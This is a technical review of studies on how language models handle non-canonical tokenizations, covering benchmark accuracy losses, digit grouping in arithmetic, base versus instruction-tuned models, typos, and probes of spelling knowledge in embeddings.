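Larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy on both short-answer and multiple-choice tasks, although only the 8B and 14B models are comparable on the multiple-choice tasks. With random tokenization, the loss was 8.5% for the 8B model and 7.2% for the 14B model on ARC, and 9.0% and 7.5% on Global-MMLU-Lite. The 14B model was slightly more robust even though its canonical accuracy was almost the same as the 8B model's on ARC (78.4% and 78.3%) and slightly lower on Global-MMLU-Lite.

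Ghosh and Jyothi warn that the 4B model's trouble with the answer format makes its multiple-choice scores arbitrary. On ARC, it scored 38.3% with canonical tokenization and 28% higher, in relative terms, with random tokenization. The low score is unlikely to reflect a lack of ability. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for the same model of 60.5% to 77.0% on a multilingual benchmark, depending on the language family, with extended reasoning turned off. Random tokenization of the prompt may simply have changed the format of the model's answers.

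### Short answers and multiple choice

Ghosh and Jyothi report larger percentage losses on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones, the reverse of the English pattern, but their percentages are not corrected for guessing. The last column below uses the average scores to make that correction for the multiple-choice tasks.

| Model and tokenization | Short answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
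|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Llama, characters | 45% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen, random | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen, characters | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemma, random | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma, characters | 17% | 23% | 34% |

After the correction, the loss is larger on multiple choice in five of the six rows, as it was in English. Gemma with character-level tokenization showed this pattern even before the correction. The correction may again overstate the loss where a model gives no valid answer.

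Losses on short answers were much larger here than in English, and the difference remains to be explained. Llama's loss with character-level tokens was 17% on the English short-answer tasks and 45% on these two. The sampling rule can't be responsible for that difference, since character-level tokenization involves no random draw. The rule may well contribute to the losses with random tokenization, because only Ghosh and Jyothi's draws can move canonical boundaries.

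Some of the difference probably comes from the languages. MGSM covers nine of the 27, including Swahili and Thai, and MLQA covers seven, so their averages cover a different set of languages from the multiple-choice averages. The tasks also differ. Several of the English short-answer benchmarks let the model write a longer response, whereas MLQA asks for a few words from the passage, so the model has little canonical text of its own to build on. Models also write non-canonical tokens more often in languages such as Swahili, which could further reduce the benefit of building on their own text.

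Qwen's MGSM results may have another problem. Its canonical score was between 44% and 46% at all three sizes, although the older Qwen2.5 7B reached 78.8% on the Chinese version of these problems. Such low and similar scores suggest that something other than the difficulty of the maths lowered them, such as a limit on answer length or the way the scoring program extracted the final number. If so, part of the loss on MGSM could come from changes in how Qwen laid out its answers.

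## Tasks on which another segmentation raises accuracy

On the benchmarks so far, non-canonical tokens nearly always reduce a model's accuracy somewhat. But when canonical tokenization makes a whole word one token, the input doesn't show which letters the word contains. Zheng and colleagues looked for tasks where this drawback might outweigh the accuracy lost to unfamiliar tokens, and built four for Llama 3.1 8B.

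| Task | Questions | Alternative segmentation | Canonical accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 1,001 | Characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Acronyms | 3,594 | Characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Describing code | 4,800 | Characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Ten-digit arithmetic | 1,000 | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In the counting task, the model is given a word that is a single token in Llama's vocabulary and counts how often its most common letter occurs. In the acronym task, it receives five random letters, such as "isman", and writes five words, one beginning with each letter. In the code task, it reads a short program in one of six programming languages and picks the description that fits it from four options, three of which describe different programs. In the arithmetic task, it adds or subtracts two ten-digit numbers and must reply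 with only the result.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these gains. Even the smallest, on counting, is more than three standard errors.

Counting and acronym tasks are about letters, so it makes sense that single characters help with them. The code result is harder to explain, because what a program does has little to do with how its words are spelled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that characters give the model more direct access to spelling cues, but split prompts made OLMo-2 worse at writing code, so finer tokens don't help with code in general. The answer format may also explain the result. The model had to reply with a single letter, and changing the tokenization can change how often a model follows such an instruction, as probably happened with Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions. Testing random tokenization on the same questions would have shown whether the characters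 themselves matter.

The four tasks also come from a search for accuracy gains on one model, so they show that another segmentation can help but not how often it does.

### Adding in groups of three

The arithmetic gain is the largest and has the clearest explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Zheng and colleagues started from the right instead. One of their problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395:

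| | From the left (canonical) | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | [849, 207, 991, 3] | [8, 492, 079, 913] |
| Second number | [487, 727, 848, 2] | [4, 877, 278, 482] |
| Sum | [133, 693, 583, 95] | [13, 369, 358, 395] |

With groups from the right, every boundary falls at a power of a thousand, so the tokens work like the digits of ordinary column addition:

- 913 + 482 = 1395. Write 395 and carry 1.
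- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358. Nothing to carry.
- 492 + 877 = 1369. Write 369 and carry 1.
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Each token of the answer comes from one column and a possible carry.

Column addition also gives the correct sum when digits are grouped from the left, but the sum's tokens may not line up with the columns. From right to left, the columns give 5, then 839 with 1 to carry, then 935, then 1336, which join to make 13369358395. This sum has eleven digits, one more than either addend, so the tokenizer would cut it as [133, 693, 583, 95]. The token 693 combines the last digit of 1336 with the first two digits of 935, and the tokens after it straddle two columns in the same way. If the sum had ten digits, its groups would have matched those of the addends.

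A ten-digit number takes four tokens whether its digits are grouped in threes from the left or from the right (a length ratio of 1), so the gain in accuracy can't come from extra tokens giving the model more computation. Grouping from the right is also less unusual than most non-canonical input, because it matches the placement of commas in ordinary text (8,492,079,913).

Misalignment with the answer probably doesn't explain all the errors. If the numbers were uniform random draws, about 60% of the sums would have eleven digits and about 21% of the differences would have fewer than ten. With equal numbers of additions and subtractions, about 41% of problems would be misaligned, yet Llama failed on 63.5% with canonical tokens. It is also unclear how Llama grouped the digits in its answers. Models usually answer in canonical tokens, and a canonical answer to this problem would be [133, 693,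 583, 95] even if the question's digits were grouped from the right.

### The earlier finding in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The idea of reversing the groups came from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024). Singh and Strouse studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which accept only text, so they forced the grouping by adding commas to the numbers. Strictly speaking, this is the canonical tokenization of a slightly different text. With eight solved examples in the prompt, commas raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

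Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the gain didn't come merely from people often writing large numbers with commas. Extra tokens didn't explain it either, since separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help and often lowered accuracy.

Singh and Strouse then tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 problems with controlled lengths. Without separators, it solved 94% of the problems in which the sum was as long as one of the addends, but only 8.25% of those in which the sum was longer than both. The number of carries made little difference. When the sum was longer than both addends, almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. If the addends are equally long, the fourth digit comes from adding their first tokens but falls in the second token of the sum, like the 6 in 693. The wrong digits followed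 no clear rule, apart from a slight tendency to be off by one.

Two thirds of the problems behind the 94% figure had addends of different lengths, such as seven and nine digits, so their digit groups didn't line up when formed from the left. GPT-3.5 could evidently handle that misalignment, but its accuracy fell when the answer had more digits than either addend.

GPT-3.5 could also solve the harder problems if it first rewrote them with commas. When the examples in the prompt showed it how to do this, its accuracy was nearly as high as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. GPT-3.5 could therefore convert between the two groupings, but did not do so when it answered directly.

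The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and weaker still in a later version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse assume that the Turbo model is smaller, and take these results as a sign that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward tokenization.

### How newer tokenizers cut numbers

GPT-3's tokenizer had no special rule for digits, so some three-digit numbers were single tokens and others weren't. Most later tokenizers follow one of three rules. Llama 2, Gemma 3 and the Qwen models make every digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 3 group digits in threes from the left. Trinity Large, Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model, groups them in threes from the right. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for this choice.

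The left-to-right rule still affected GPT-5's accuracy at addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had several models add pairs of equally long numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Misalignment between the addends' tokens and the answer's can't explain this, because with equally long addends it depends only on whether the sum gains a digit. Bie and colleagues point instead to the short token left over at the end of other numbers. In [849, 207, 991, 3], for example, the last column carries at ten and all the others at a thousand, so the model needs two rules for carrying.

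Single-digit tokens avoid both problems but may create another, because the models that use them more often misaligned the two numbers by one or more places. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors, though the models also differ in many other ways.

Splitting numbers into single digits can lower the accuracy of a model trained on a different segmentation. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (November 2026) describes a method for building an exact calculator into a model's weights. When the calculator wrote its results as single digits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which was trained on longer number tokens, solved only 22 of 60 GSM8K problems, down from 41. With three-digit tokens it solved 42. Qwen 3.5 4B, whose own tokenizer uses single digits, showed no drop. In four of the 19 problems that Granite lost, the single-digit tokens led it to question its own correct arithmetic. In one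 case it wrote "That's not right" after 5 × 250 = 1250.

### Why CUTE shows a loss

Llama 3.1 8B, the model that gained on all four constructed tasks, lost accuracy on *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), an existing test of spelling and string manipulation where characters should help if they help with counting letters. *CUTE* was among Zheng and colleagues' 20 benchmarks. The model scored 68.0% with canonical tokens, and its score fell by 15.3 points with characters and 11.1 points with random tokenization.

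Part of the reason is that six of CUTE's 14 question types test whole words rather than letters, for example by having the model delete every "the" from a sentence or choose the word closer in meaning to "happy". Edman and colleagues included them to check whether a model that fails on letters at least understands the task. Splitting the text into characters doesn't help with these questions and makes the words harder for the model to read.

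The word questions probably don't account for the whole loss, however. If all 14 question types count equally, the word questions would have had to lose about 36 points on average for the letter questions to have lost nothing. Llama's largest loss on any other short-answer benchmark was 18 points. If the word questions lost that much, the letter questions lost about 13. So splitting text into characters seems to have lowered accuracy even on questions about letters.

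In the constructed tasks, the model writes a number for a count or ordinary words for an acronym, but CUTE's letter questions often require a string that isn't a word, such as "thebreb", which is "there" with a "b" after every "e". Seeing the input's letters may not help much if the hard part is producing the output. CUTE prompts also contain four solved examples, so the model has much more text to read in unfamiliar tokens. Some of the questions were also easy already. Edman and colleagues found that most models could spell out common words almost perfectly, so splitting those words into characters could improve accuracy very little.

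OLMo-2's results show a faint sign of a benefit. On 18 of the 20 benchmarks, it lost more with character-level tokenization than with random tokenization. CUTE was one of the two exceptions, with a loss of 5.7 points for character-level tokenization and 10.2 for random. Direct access to the letters may have offset some of the loss.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on questions about the letters of words in canonically tokenized text. Accuracy at counting a letter was only weakly related to how many tokens the word had (an average correlation of −0.05) and more strongly related to how often the letter occurred (−0.31). Finding the position of a letter was much harder, and models did worse when the letter was inside a long token. If long tokens are the cause, character-level input should help more with locating letters than with counting them, but nobody seems to have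 tested this yet.

The gains on the constructed tasks came without any change to Llama's weights, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems, and the canonical tokens made that ability harder to use. This is clearest for arithmetic, where the two segmentations are equally long. The letter tasks lack a control for the extra tokens, and the ability involved in the code task may not be understanding code. The losses on CUTE and in Granite are consistent with the same explanation. A new segmentation helps when the information it exposes helps the model more than the less familiar tokens hurt it, and for most tasks it exposes nothing that the model needs.

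### Choosing a segmentation for each input

Raising accuracy this way requires knowing in advance which segmentation suits a question. For numbers, a simple rule is enough. For other text, researchers have mostly tried several segmentations and combined the results. *Improving Self Consistency in LLMs through Probabilistic Tokenization* (2024) proposes sampling several tokenizations of a reasoning problem, having the model answer each, and taking the most common answer.

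Jain and colleagues compared this kind of variation with the usual one, temperature sampling, which keeps the prompt the same and draws output tokens at random. On HumanEval, OLMo-2 solved a few problems only with split prompts, but this may partly reflect luck, since each method had a limited number of tries. Overall, temperature sampling solved more problems with the same number of attempts. Splitting a prompt makes it longer, and temperature sampling also had a clear advantage when both methods used the same number of prompt tokens. Jain and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether particular segmentations help with particular tasks.

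*LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective method that chooses the segmentation by language. It keeps a model's vocabulary but estimates separate token probabilities for each language, then picks the segmentation that is most probable under any of them. The paper's example is the German word "Rathaus" (city hall), made up of "Rat" and "haus". A tokenizer trained mostly on English merges "t" and "h" early, so it can't produce [Rat, haus] even if both tokens are in its vocabulary.

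The method put more token boundaries between morphemes in all four Latin-script languages tested. But when Meister and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with the new segmentations and tested them on grammar, only one of nine differences from the original tokenizer was statistically significant. Fine-tuning lets a model adapt to either segmentation, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit for an unchanged model. It does suggest that a linguistically better segmentation doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance.

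## Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark results are for instruction-tuned models only. A base model that receives a request split into single characters writes mostly gibberish. The difference is puzzling because instruction tuning normally includes no non-canonical tokenizations. Either the tuning teaches a model to understand split words without showing it any, or the base model already understands them and answers badly for some other reason.

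### OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, stage by stage

To find out when the change happens, Zheng and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-2 and of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Each comes in four versions: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, one after direct preference optimisation on comparisons of responses, and the final model.

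The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, split into single characters. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers put "Question:" before the request and "Answer:" after it. They used three measures:

- **Spelling** is the share of words in the answer that are among the 10,000 most common English words. One-letter words don't count, because base models sometimes repeat a single letter over and over, and every letter is on the list.
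- **Grammaticality** is one minus the number of mistakes per word that an automatic grammar checker finds. Any answer with a spelling score below 0.5 gets zero, since the checker finds nothing wrong with a long row of repeated letters.
- **Win rate** is how often a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to the one that the same model gave to the canonical prompt. A rate of 50% means that splitting the prompt did no harm. Only this measure takes account of whether the answer is relevant.

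Neither base model scored above 0.317 on spelling or 0.260 on grammaticality. All three measures were much higher in the later versions, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced much of the improvement.

Even a perfectly written answer would have a spelling score below 1, because names and rare words count as errors. The grammaticality score also depends on spelling, since it is zero for any answer with too few common words. Both scores therefore mainly measure whether the output consists of recognisable words.

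They don't show whether the model understood the request. In one example, a user who likes to have guests at home asks for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The base model's reply includes the words "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome" before it gets stuck in a loop. Despite the terrible spelling, the reply evidently draws on what the user wrote.

The final instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 has nearly the opposite problem. It writes fluently after character-level prompts but loses most of its above-chance performance on multiple-choice questions tokenized the same way. On AlpacaEval, its answers to character-level prompts won 38.7% of comparisons with its answers to canonically tokenized prompts. The fluency of a model's output is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it processed the prompt.

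### Which part of fine-tuning matters

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on some of Tülu 3's instruction data. With character-level prompts, the resulting model had a spelling score of 0.786. They repeated the training with one change at a time to see which changes would bring the gibberish back.

Fine-tuning normally computes the loss only on the response, so it doesn't train the model to write requests. This might explain why a tuned model doesn't imitate the style of the user's text. But a model fine-tuned with the loss computed on the whole sequence, as in pretraining, still gave coherent answers to prompts tokenized character by character.

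Another possibility was that the chat format's special tokens signal the model to write properly. The researchers replaced them with the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:" in both training and testing, and the model again handled non-canonical tokenizations well. The larger base models had failed with the same two words in their prompts, so the words do not have this effect without fine-tuning.

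Removing the format altogether, so that the response directly followed the request, lowered the spelling score to 0.070. The model had trained on the same requests and responses as before, so good examples of answers aren't enough. It also needs to be able to identify where the request ends. However, a model this small might write poorly without a format even after a canonical prompt, and ruling that out would require its answers to such prompts.

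The last change kept the chat format but removed the requests. The researchers cut each response in two and presented the beginning as the user's turn and the rest as the model's. In one example, a sports commentary script breaks off after the commentator welcomes the viewers and resumes in the model's turn. On test prompts that were also unfinished responses, the spelling score was 0.181 and the grammaticality score 0.158. During training, the text had continued in the same style across the turn boundary, so the model did not learn to change its style there.

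The two scores also suggest that this model either wrote fairly normal text or failed almost completely. Grammaticality can't exceed 1 and is zero for answers with a spelling score below 0.5. If the reported figures are averages over answers, at least 16% of the answers must therefore have consisted mostly of common words, and the rest must have had an average spelling score of at most 0.12. One would expect this pattern if garbled words in the context make further garbled words more likely.

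Zheng and colleagues conclude that the request and the answer must be separate dialogue turns, marked by a template. At one point they describe the marker as a special token, but the ordinary words "Question:" and "Answer:" also worked in their experiments. These findings come from one small model and one fine-tuning dataset.

### Can base models read split words?

Two further tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were meant to separate reading from writing. Each used 500 words from the list of common English words.

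The Word Repeat prompt contains an instruction to repeat each word while correcting any typos, one solved example in canonical tokens, and a word such as "revelation" split into single characters. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The base model can therefore recover the word from its letters about as well as the tuned one.

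In the Identifying Misspellings task, the model chooses which of two words contains an error. One is a correctly spelled word tokenized as single characters, such as "farmer", and the other is a misspelling in its canonical tokenization, such as "farme". The prompt begins with ten solved examples. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model scored 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

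Zheng and colleagues describe both results as random, which is right only for the base model. The tuned model's score is 2.6 standard errors above chance, with a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 words. The effect is small, equivalent to the model identifying the correct answer for about 12% of the words and picking at random for the rest.

They use these results to explain the gibberish. On their account, both models recognise the words in a character-level prompt but treat them as misspelled. The base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, and a text full of errors usually continues with more errors. The tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

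This fits the fine-tuning experiments well. The model wrote gibberish when there was no boundary between request and answer, and when the text on both sides of the boundary had the same style. In both cases, it hadn't learned to switch to fluent prose at a particular point.

### How well the explanation holds up

The claim that base models can read split words has reasonable support, but Word Repeat is a weak test of it. Repeating a word requires only its spelling, so a model could assemble "revelation" from its letters without using its meaning. Asking for a synonym or a definition would be more informative. The instruction to correct typos also implies that the input may contain errors, so a high score could mean that the model recognised a correctly spelled word or that it treated the word as a misspelling and corrected it. The canjeero answer is better evidence that the model uses meaning,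 but it is a single example chosen by the researchers.

The claim that models take split words for misspelled rests on the other test, whose result is harder to interpret. A model would score 50% if it judged both options equally misspelled, if it couldn't spot misspellings at all, or if it always answered "A". Testing the same pairs with both words in canonical tokens would help distinguish these cases. If the model had treated splitting a word as a worse error than changing one letter, it should have kept choosing the split word and scored far below 50%.

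Asking a model for its judgement also has a more general problem, which is that its answers can differ from the probabilities it assigns. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They asked each model which sentence was better and also checked which one it gave the higher probability. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities than by their answers.

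An 8-billion-parameter model that fails to point out a misspelling may therefore still process misspelled and split words differently. Measuring probabilities could test more directly whether a model treats split words as errors. If it does, reading split words should raise the probability it assigns to misspelled words later in the text.

Alternatively, the base model may be imitating the tokens rather than the supposed errors. After a long run of single-letter tokens, it may continue in single-letter tokens, which it has had very little practice writing. A model that loses its place in a word might double letters, as in "haviin" and "hoome". This explanation would fit the fine-tuning experiments equally well. It should be easy to check by looking at whether the model wrote "hoome" in single-letter tokens or larger ones.

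Both tests also used only one model family. OLMo-2 would be a good second family to test because its instruction-tuned version handles character-level questions much worse. If its base version also failed at Word Repeat, trouble reading the input would partly explain its gibberish. Yang and colleagues found that models rebuild words from single letters internally, but they studied only instruction-tuned models, so evidence from hidden states can't yet settle the question.

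Models that answer in fluent prose continue to do so when the prompt is segmented differently. Other behaviour that models learn from canonical text, such as refusing harmful requests, does not always carry over to other segmentations.

### Scrambled text

If models treat split words as misspelled, it should help to know how base and tuned models handle real misspellings. But unlike a typo, which is common in training text, a non-canonical tokenization is new to the model and leaves every letter correct.

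*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested a much more severe kind of error. It shuffled the letters of words in recent news sentences, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked for the original text. With every word fully shuffled, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed about 95% of the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) between the scrambled sentences and the originals. GPT-3.5 removed more than 70%, while Llama 2 70B's output was further from the original than the scrambled text was.

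Cao and colleagues also tested an easier version, which kept the first and last letters of each word in place, and asked multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage. Six of their open models came in a base and a tuned version, and the table lists the base version first. The last column gives the accuracy left after scrambling, corrected much as it would be for guessing. The baseline is each model's accuracy when random letters replaced the passage.

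| Model | Edit distance removed | Accuracy with the original passage | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% / 2% | 47% / 82% | 54% / 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44% / 26% | 66% / 85% | 61% / 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% / 43% | 88% / 96% | 75% / 67% |
| Falcon 40B | 13% / 18% | 59% / 66% | 55% / 73% |
| Falcon 180B | 88% / 71% | 85% / 75% | 62% / 61% |
| MPT 30B | 52% / 33% | 63% / 65% | 64% / 85% |

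These models didn't need instruction tuning to make sense of scrambled words. The base version restored the text better in five of the six pairs. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which counts any comment or paraphrase that a chat model adds as an error. But the tuned models had no consistent advantage on the questions either. Compared with the base versions, retention was lower in all three tuned Llama 2 models, higher in Falcon 40B and MPT 30B, and the same in Falcon 180B.

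### Ordinary typos

Results are similar for newer models and more realistic errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families and their nine tuned versions on questions in 12 languages. They wrote a program that added typing errors to the questions, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed by different hands, but left numbers and instructions intact.

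Tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models when the text contained typos. On maths problems, for example, the tuned Gemma models' average score fell from about 48 to 33 when the program put typos in 40% of the words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves performance but not robustness. Comparing points lost is somewhat unfair to the tuned models, however, because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score.

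Zheng and colleagues trace robustness to instruction tuning, whereas Zhao and colleagues find no clear gain from it, but the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples and judged how well they wrote. Zhao and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt and mostly checked whether the answer was correct. The examples show a base model what an answer looks like, and many of the answers are short, so its writing has less room to go wrong. The most likely explanation for both results is that tuning mainly changes how a model writes after strange input, and does much less for its ability to read that input.

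Typos are only a stand-in for split words, so this remains an inference. A direct test would give the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model the same benchmark, with solved examples in canonical tokens and the final question split into single-character tokens.

### Does the network treat splits like typos?

Models also process scrambled words internally in a way that resembles how they would need to process split ones. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) took words of at least ten letters that are single tokens, such as "relationship", and shuffled some of the inner letters to get "relatinioshp". In three instruction-tuned Llama models, they then compared the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word with that of the intact word. The two states were unrelated at the input but became more similar from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters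 shuffled, the similarity was almost perfect by the last layer, and with all of them shuffled it reached about 0.5.

Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models mainly used the letters rather than the context to identify the word. That is plausible because the letters are usually enough. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) concludes that English text loses only a limited amount of information when the letters inside its words are rearranged. A split word should be even easier to identify from its letters, since they are all in the right order.

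Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". In one condition, they inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, so "young" became "youneg", tokenized as [you, neg]. In another, they kept the correct spelling but split the word into the same number of tokens, as in [y, oung]. They then looked for neurons (single units inside the MLP) that were more active for the typo than for either the split word or the intact one.

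A small number of neurons responded especially strongly to typos, but this is only weak evidence that models can tell a misspelled word from a correctly spelled one split into unusual pieces. The result would be surprising if the network processed both in exactly the same way. However, the neurons may be responding to an odd inserted character, such as the digit in "s5wan", rather than to the misspelling itself. They evidently help with ordinary text too. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on definitions with a typo fell from 86% to 73%, and accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on either.

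## What models know about the spelling of their tokens

Token numbers don't encode spelling, so a model that treats [t, he] as "the" must have learned in training how these tokens are related. A model that can spell a word on request must also have learned which letters the word's tokens contain. Researchers have looked for this knowledge mainly with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal vectors.

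### Letters in the embeddings

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. They report F1 scores of 93.7 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 84.3 for GPT-2. F1 penalises both missed letters and false alarms, and guessing would score about 50 because half of the tokens contained the letter.

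Those headline scores are probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the scores match the original results for the letter z alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, with GPT-J scoring only 83 to 86 on A, E, O and U. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test over the whole alphabet, the probes were right 88.0% of the time for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2.

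Even with 88% accuracy per letter, 26 probes that made independent errors would get every letter right for only about 4% of tokens, and they would not give the order of the letters. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) tested whether a token's full spelling could be recovered from its embedding. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small language model that receives one embedding and writes out the token's letters. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly for GPT-2 Medium, 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large and 40.9% for AraBERT, an Arabic model.

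### What the probe might learn by itself

A probe is trained on thousands of correct spellings, so a good score could come from what it learned in training instead of from the embeddings. To check this, both teams also trained probes on random vectors. Such a probe can memorise its training tokens and learn common letter sequences, but a random vector contains no information about how a new token is spelled. With random vectors, SpellingBee spelled none of the test tokens correctly, and Kaushal and Mahowald's probes fell to about chance.

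Comparing with random vectors doesn't rule out help from related words. The embeddings of "diver" and "diving" are probably close together, so a probe that has learned to spell one could get most of the other right even if neither embedding contained any information about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald kept all forms of a word together in either the training set or the test set. Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 training tokens most similar to each test token, along with any that shared its dictionary form. This filtering roughly halved SpellingBee's success rate, to 16.5% for GPT-2, 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large and 19.5% for AraBERT.

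Length is another shortcut, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When Sato and Sasano matched lengths, their result for GPT-J fell from 88.0% to 84.0%. Grammar also helps, since about 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on predicted parts of speech and name categories alone, and the better of their two main versions scored 61.2, against 49.7 for random labels. Grammar therefore explains some, but far from all, of the letter information.

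Probes can also miss spelling information that embeddings contain. CharacterBERT computes each word's embedding from its letters, yet the SpellingBee probe spelled only 12.9% of its words correctly under the strictest filter. Either the model had discarded much of the spelling or the probe couldn't recover it. When Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings specifically for spelling, a new probe correctly spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens, so vectors of this kind can encode the spelling of most tokens. The 16.5% for GPT-2 is best read as a minimum for how much spelling its embeddings encode.

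Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 newer models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a sentence unrelated to its spelling, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Probes predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letter from the hidden states at the word. In all 16 models, the probes did better than predictions from simple facts about the word, such as its length and the set of letters in it. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings, and it didn't grow reliably with model size.

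Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves the probe a shortcut. They held out whole words but not tokens, so a test word can end in a token that the probe has already seen. If a training word and a test word both end in the token "ing", the probe only has to learn that this token ends in "g".

### Where the knowledge comes from

GPT-2 can tokenize closely related strings very differently. It splits "dictionaries" into [diction, aries], which has no token in common with "dictionary". Without a space in front, the two words become [d, ictionary] and [d, iction, aries], and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes [d, icion, ary]. These five strings use eight different tokens. A model could learn each connection between them separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning how tokens are spelled is a more general solution, which would work even for a split not seen in training.

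They estimated how often this matters by searching a sixth of the Pile, a large collection of English text, for 466 common long words. On average, a word had more than 200 different tokenizations. Differences in capitalization and spacing accounted for about 18 of these, and most of the rest probably came from misspellings.

Other sources seem less important. Rare tokens were slightly easier to probe than frequent ones, but the reverse should be true if models learned mainly from words that people spell out letter by letter. Probes of GPT-J identified first letters (95.2%) and second letters (94.5%) almost equally well, although learning from alphabetical word lists should favour the first letter.

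Kaushal and Mahowald tested the effect of varied tokenization by training simple word vectors, which learn only from neighbouring tokens, on the same text with different amounts of random splitting. The letter probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokenization, 66.0 when 5% of words could be randomly split into two tokens, and 62.3 at 50%. The score may fall at 50% because each token appears less often in a small corpus when splits vary more. The gain at 5% is small, and these vectors are much simpler than a transformer, but an early version of *StochasTok* also reports that random splitting during pretraining helps language models learn spelling.

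Sato and Sasano found that letter information can also arise as a by-product of predicting the next token. They trained small GPT-style models on altered versions of the same web text and measured the accuracy of letter probes, with these results:

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary item replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
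| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The first alteration keeps the sentence structure but breaks any connection between spelling and meaning, and most of the letter information disappears. The second alteration leaves no words at all, so the 58.2% must come from the tokenizer.

The places where BPE splits text carry some information about the letters in its tokens. If "a" and "b" are merged early, a token ending in "a" will rarely come before one starting with "b", because the tokenizer would usually have joined those two letters first. A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore has some evidence about their letters. Sato and Sasano tested this with a simplified tokenizer on text with random letters. Accuracy was 62.4%, but it fell to 50.1% when they swapped the tokens at random for others of the same length.

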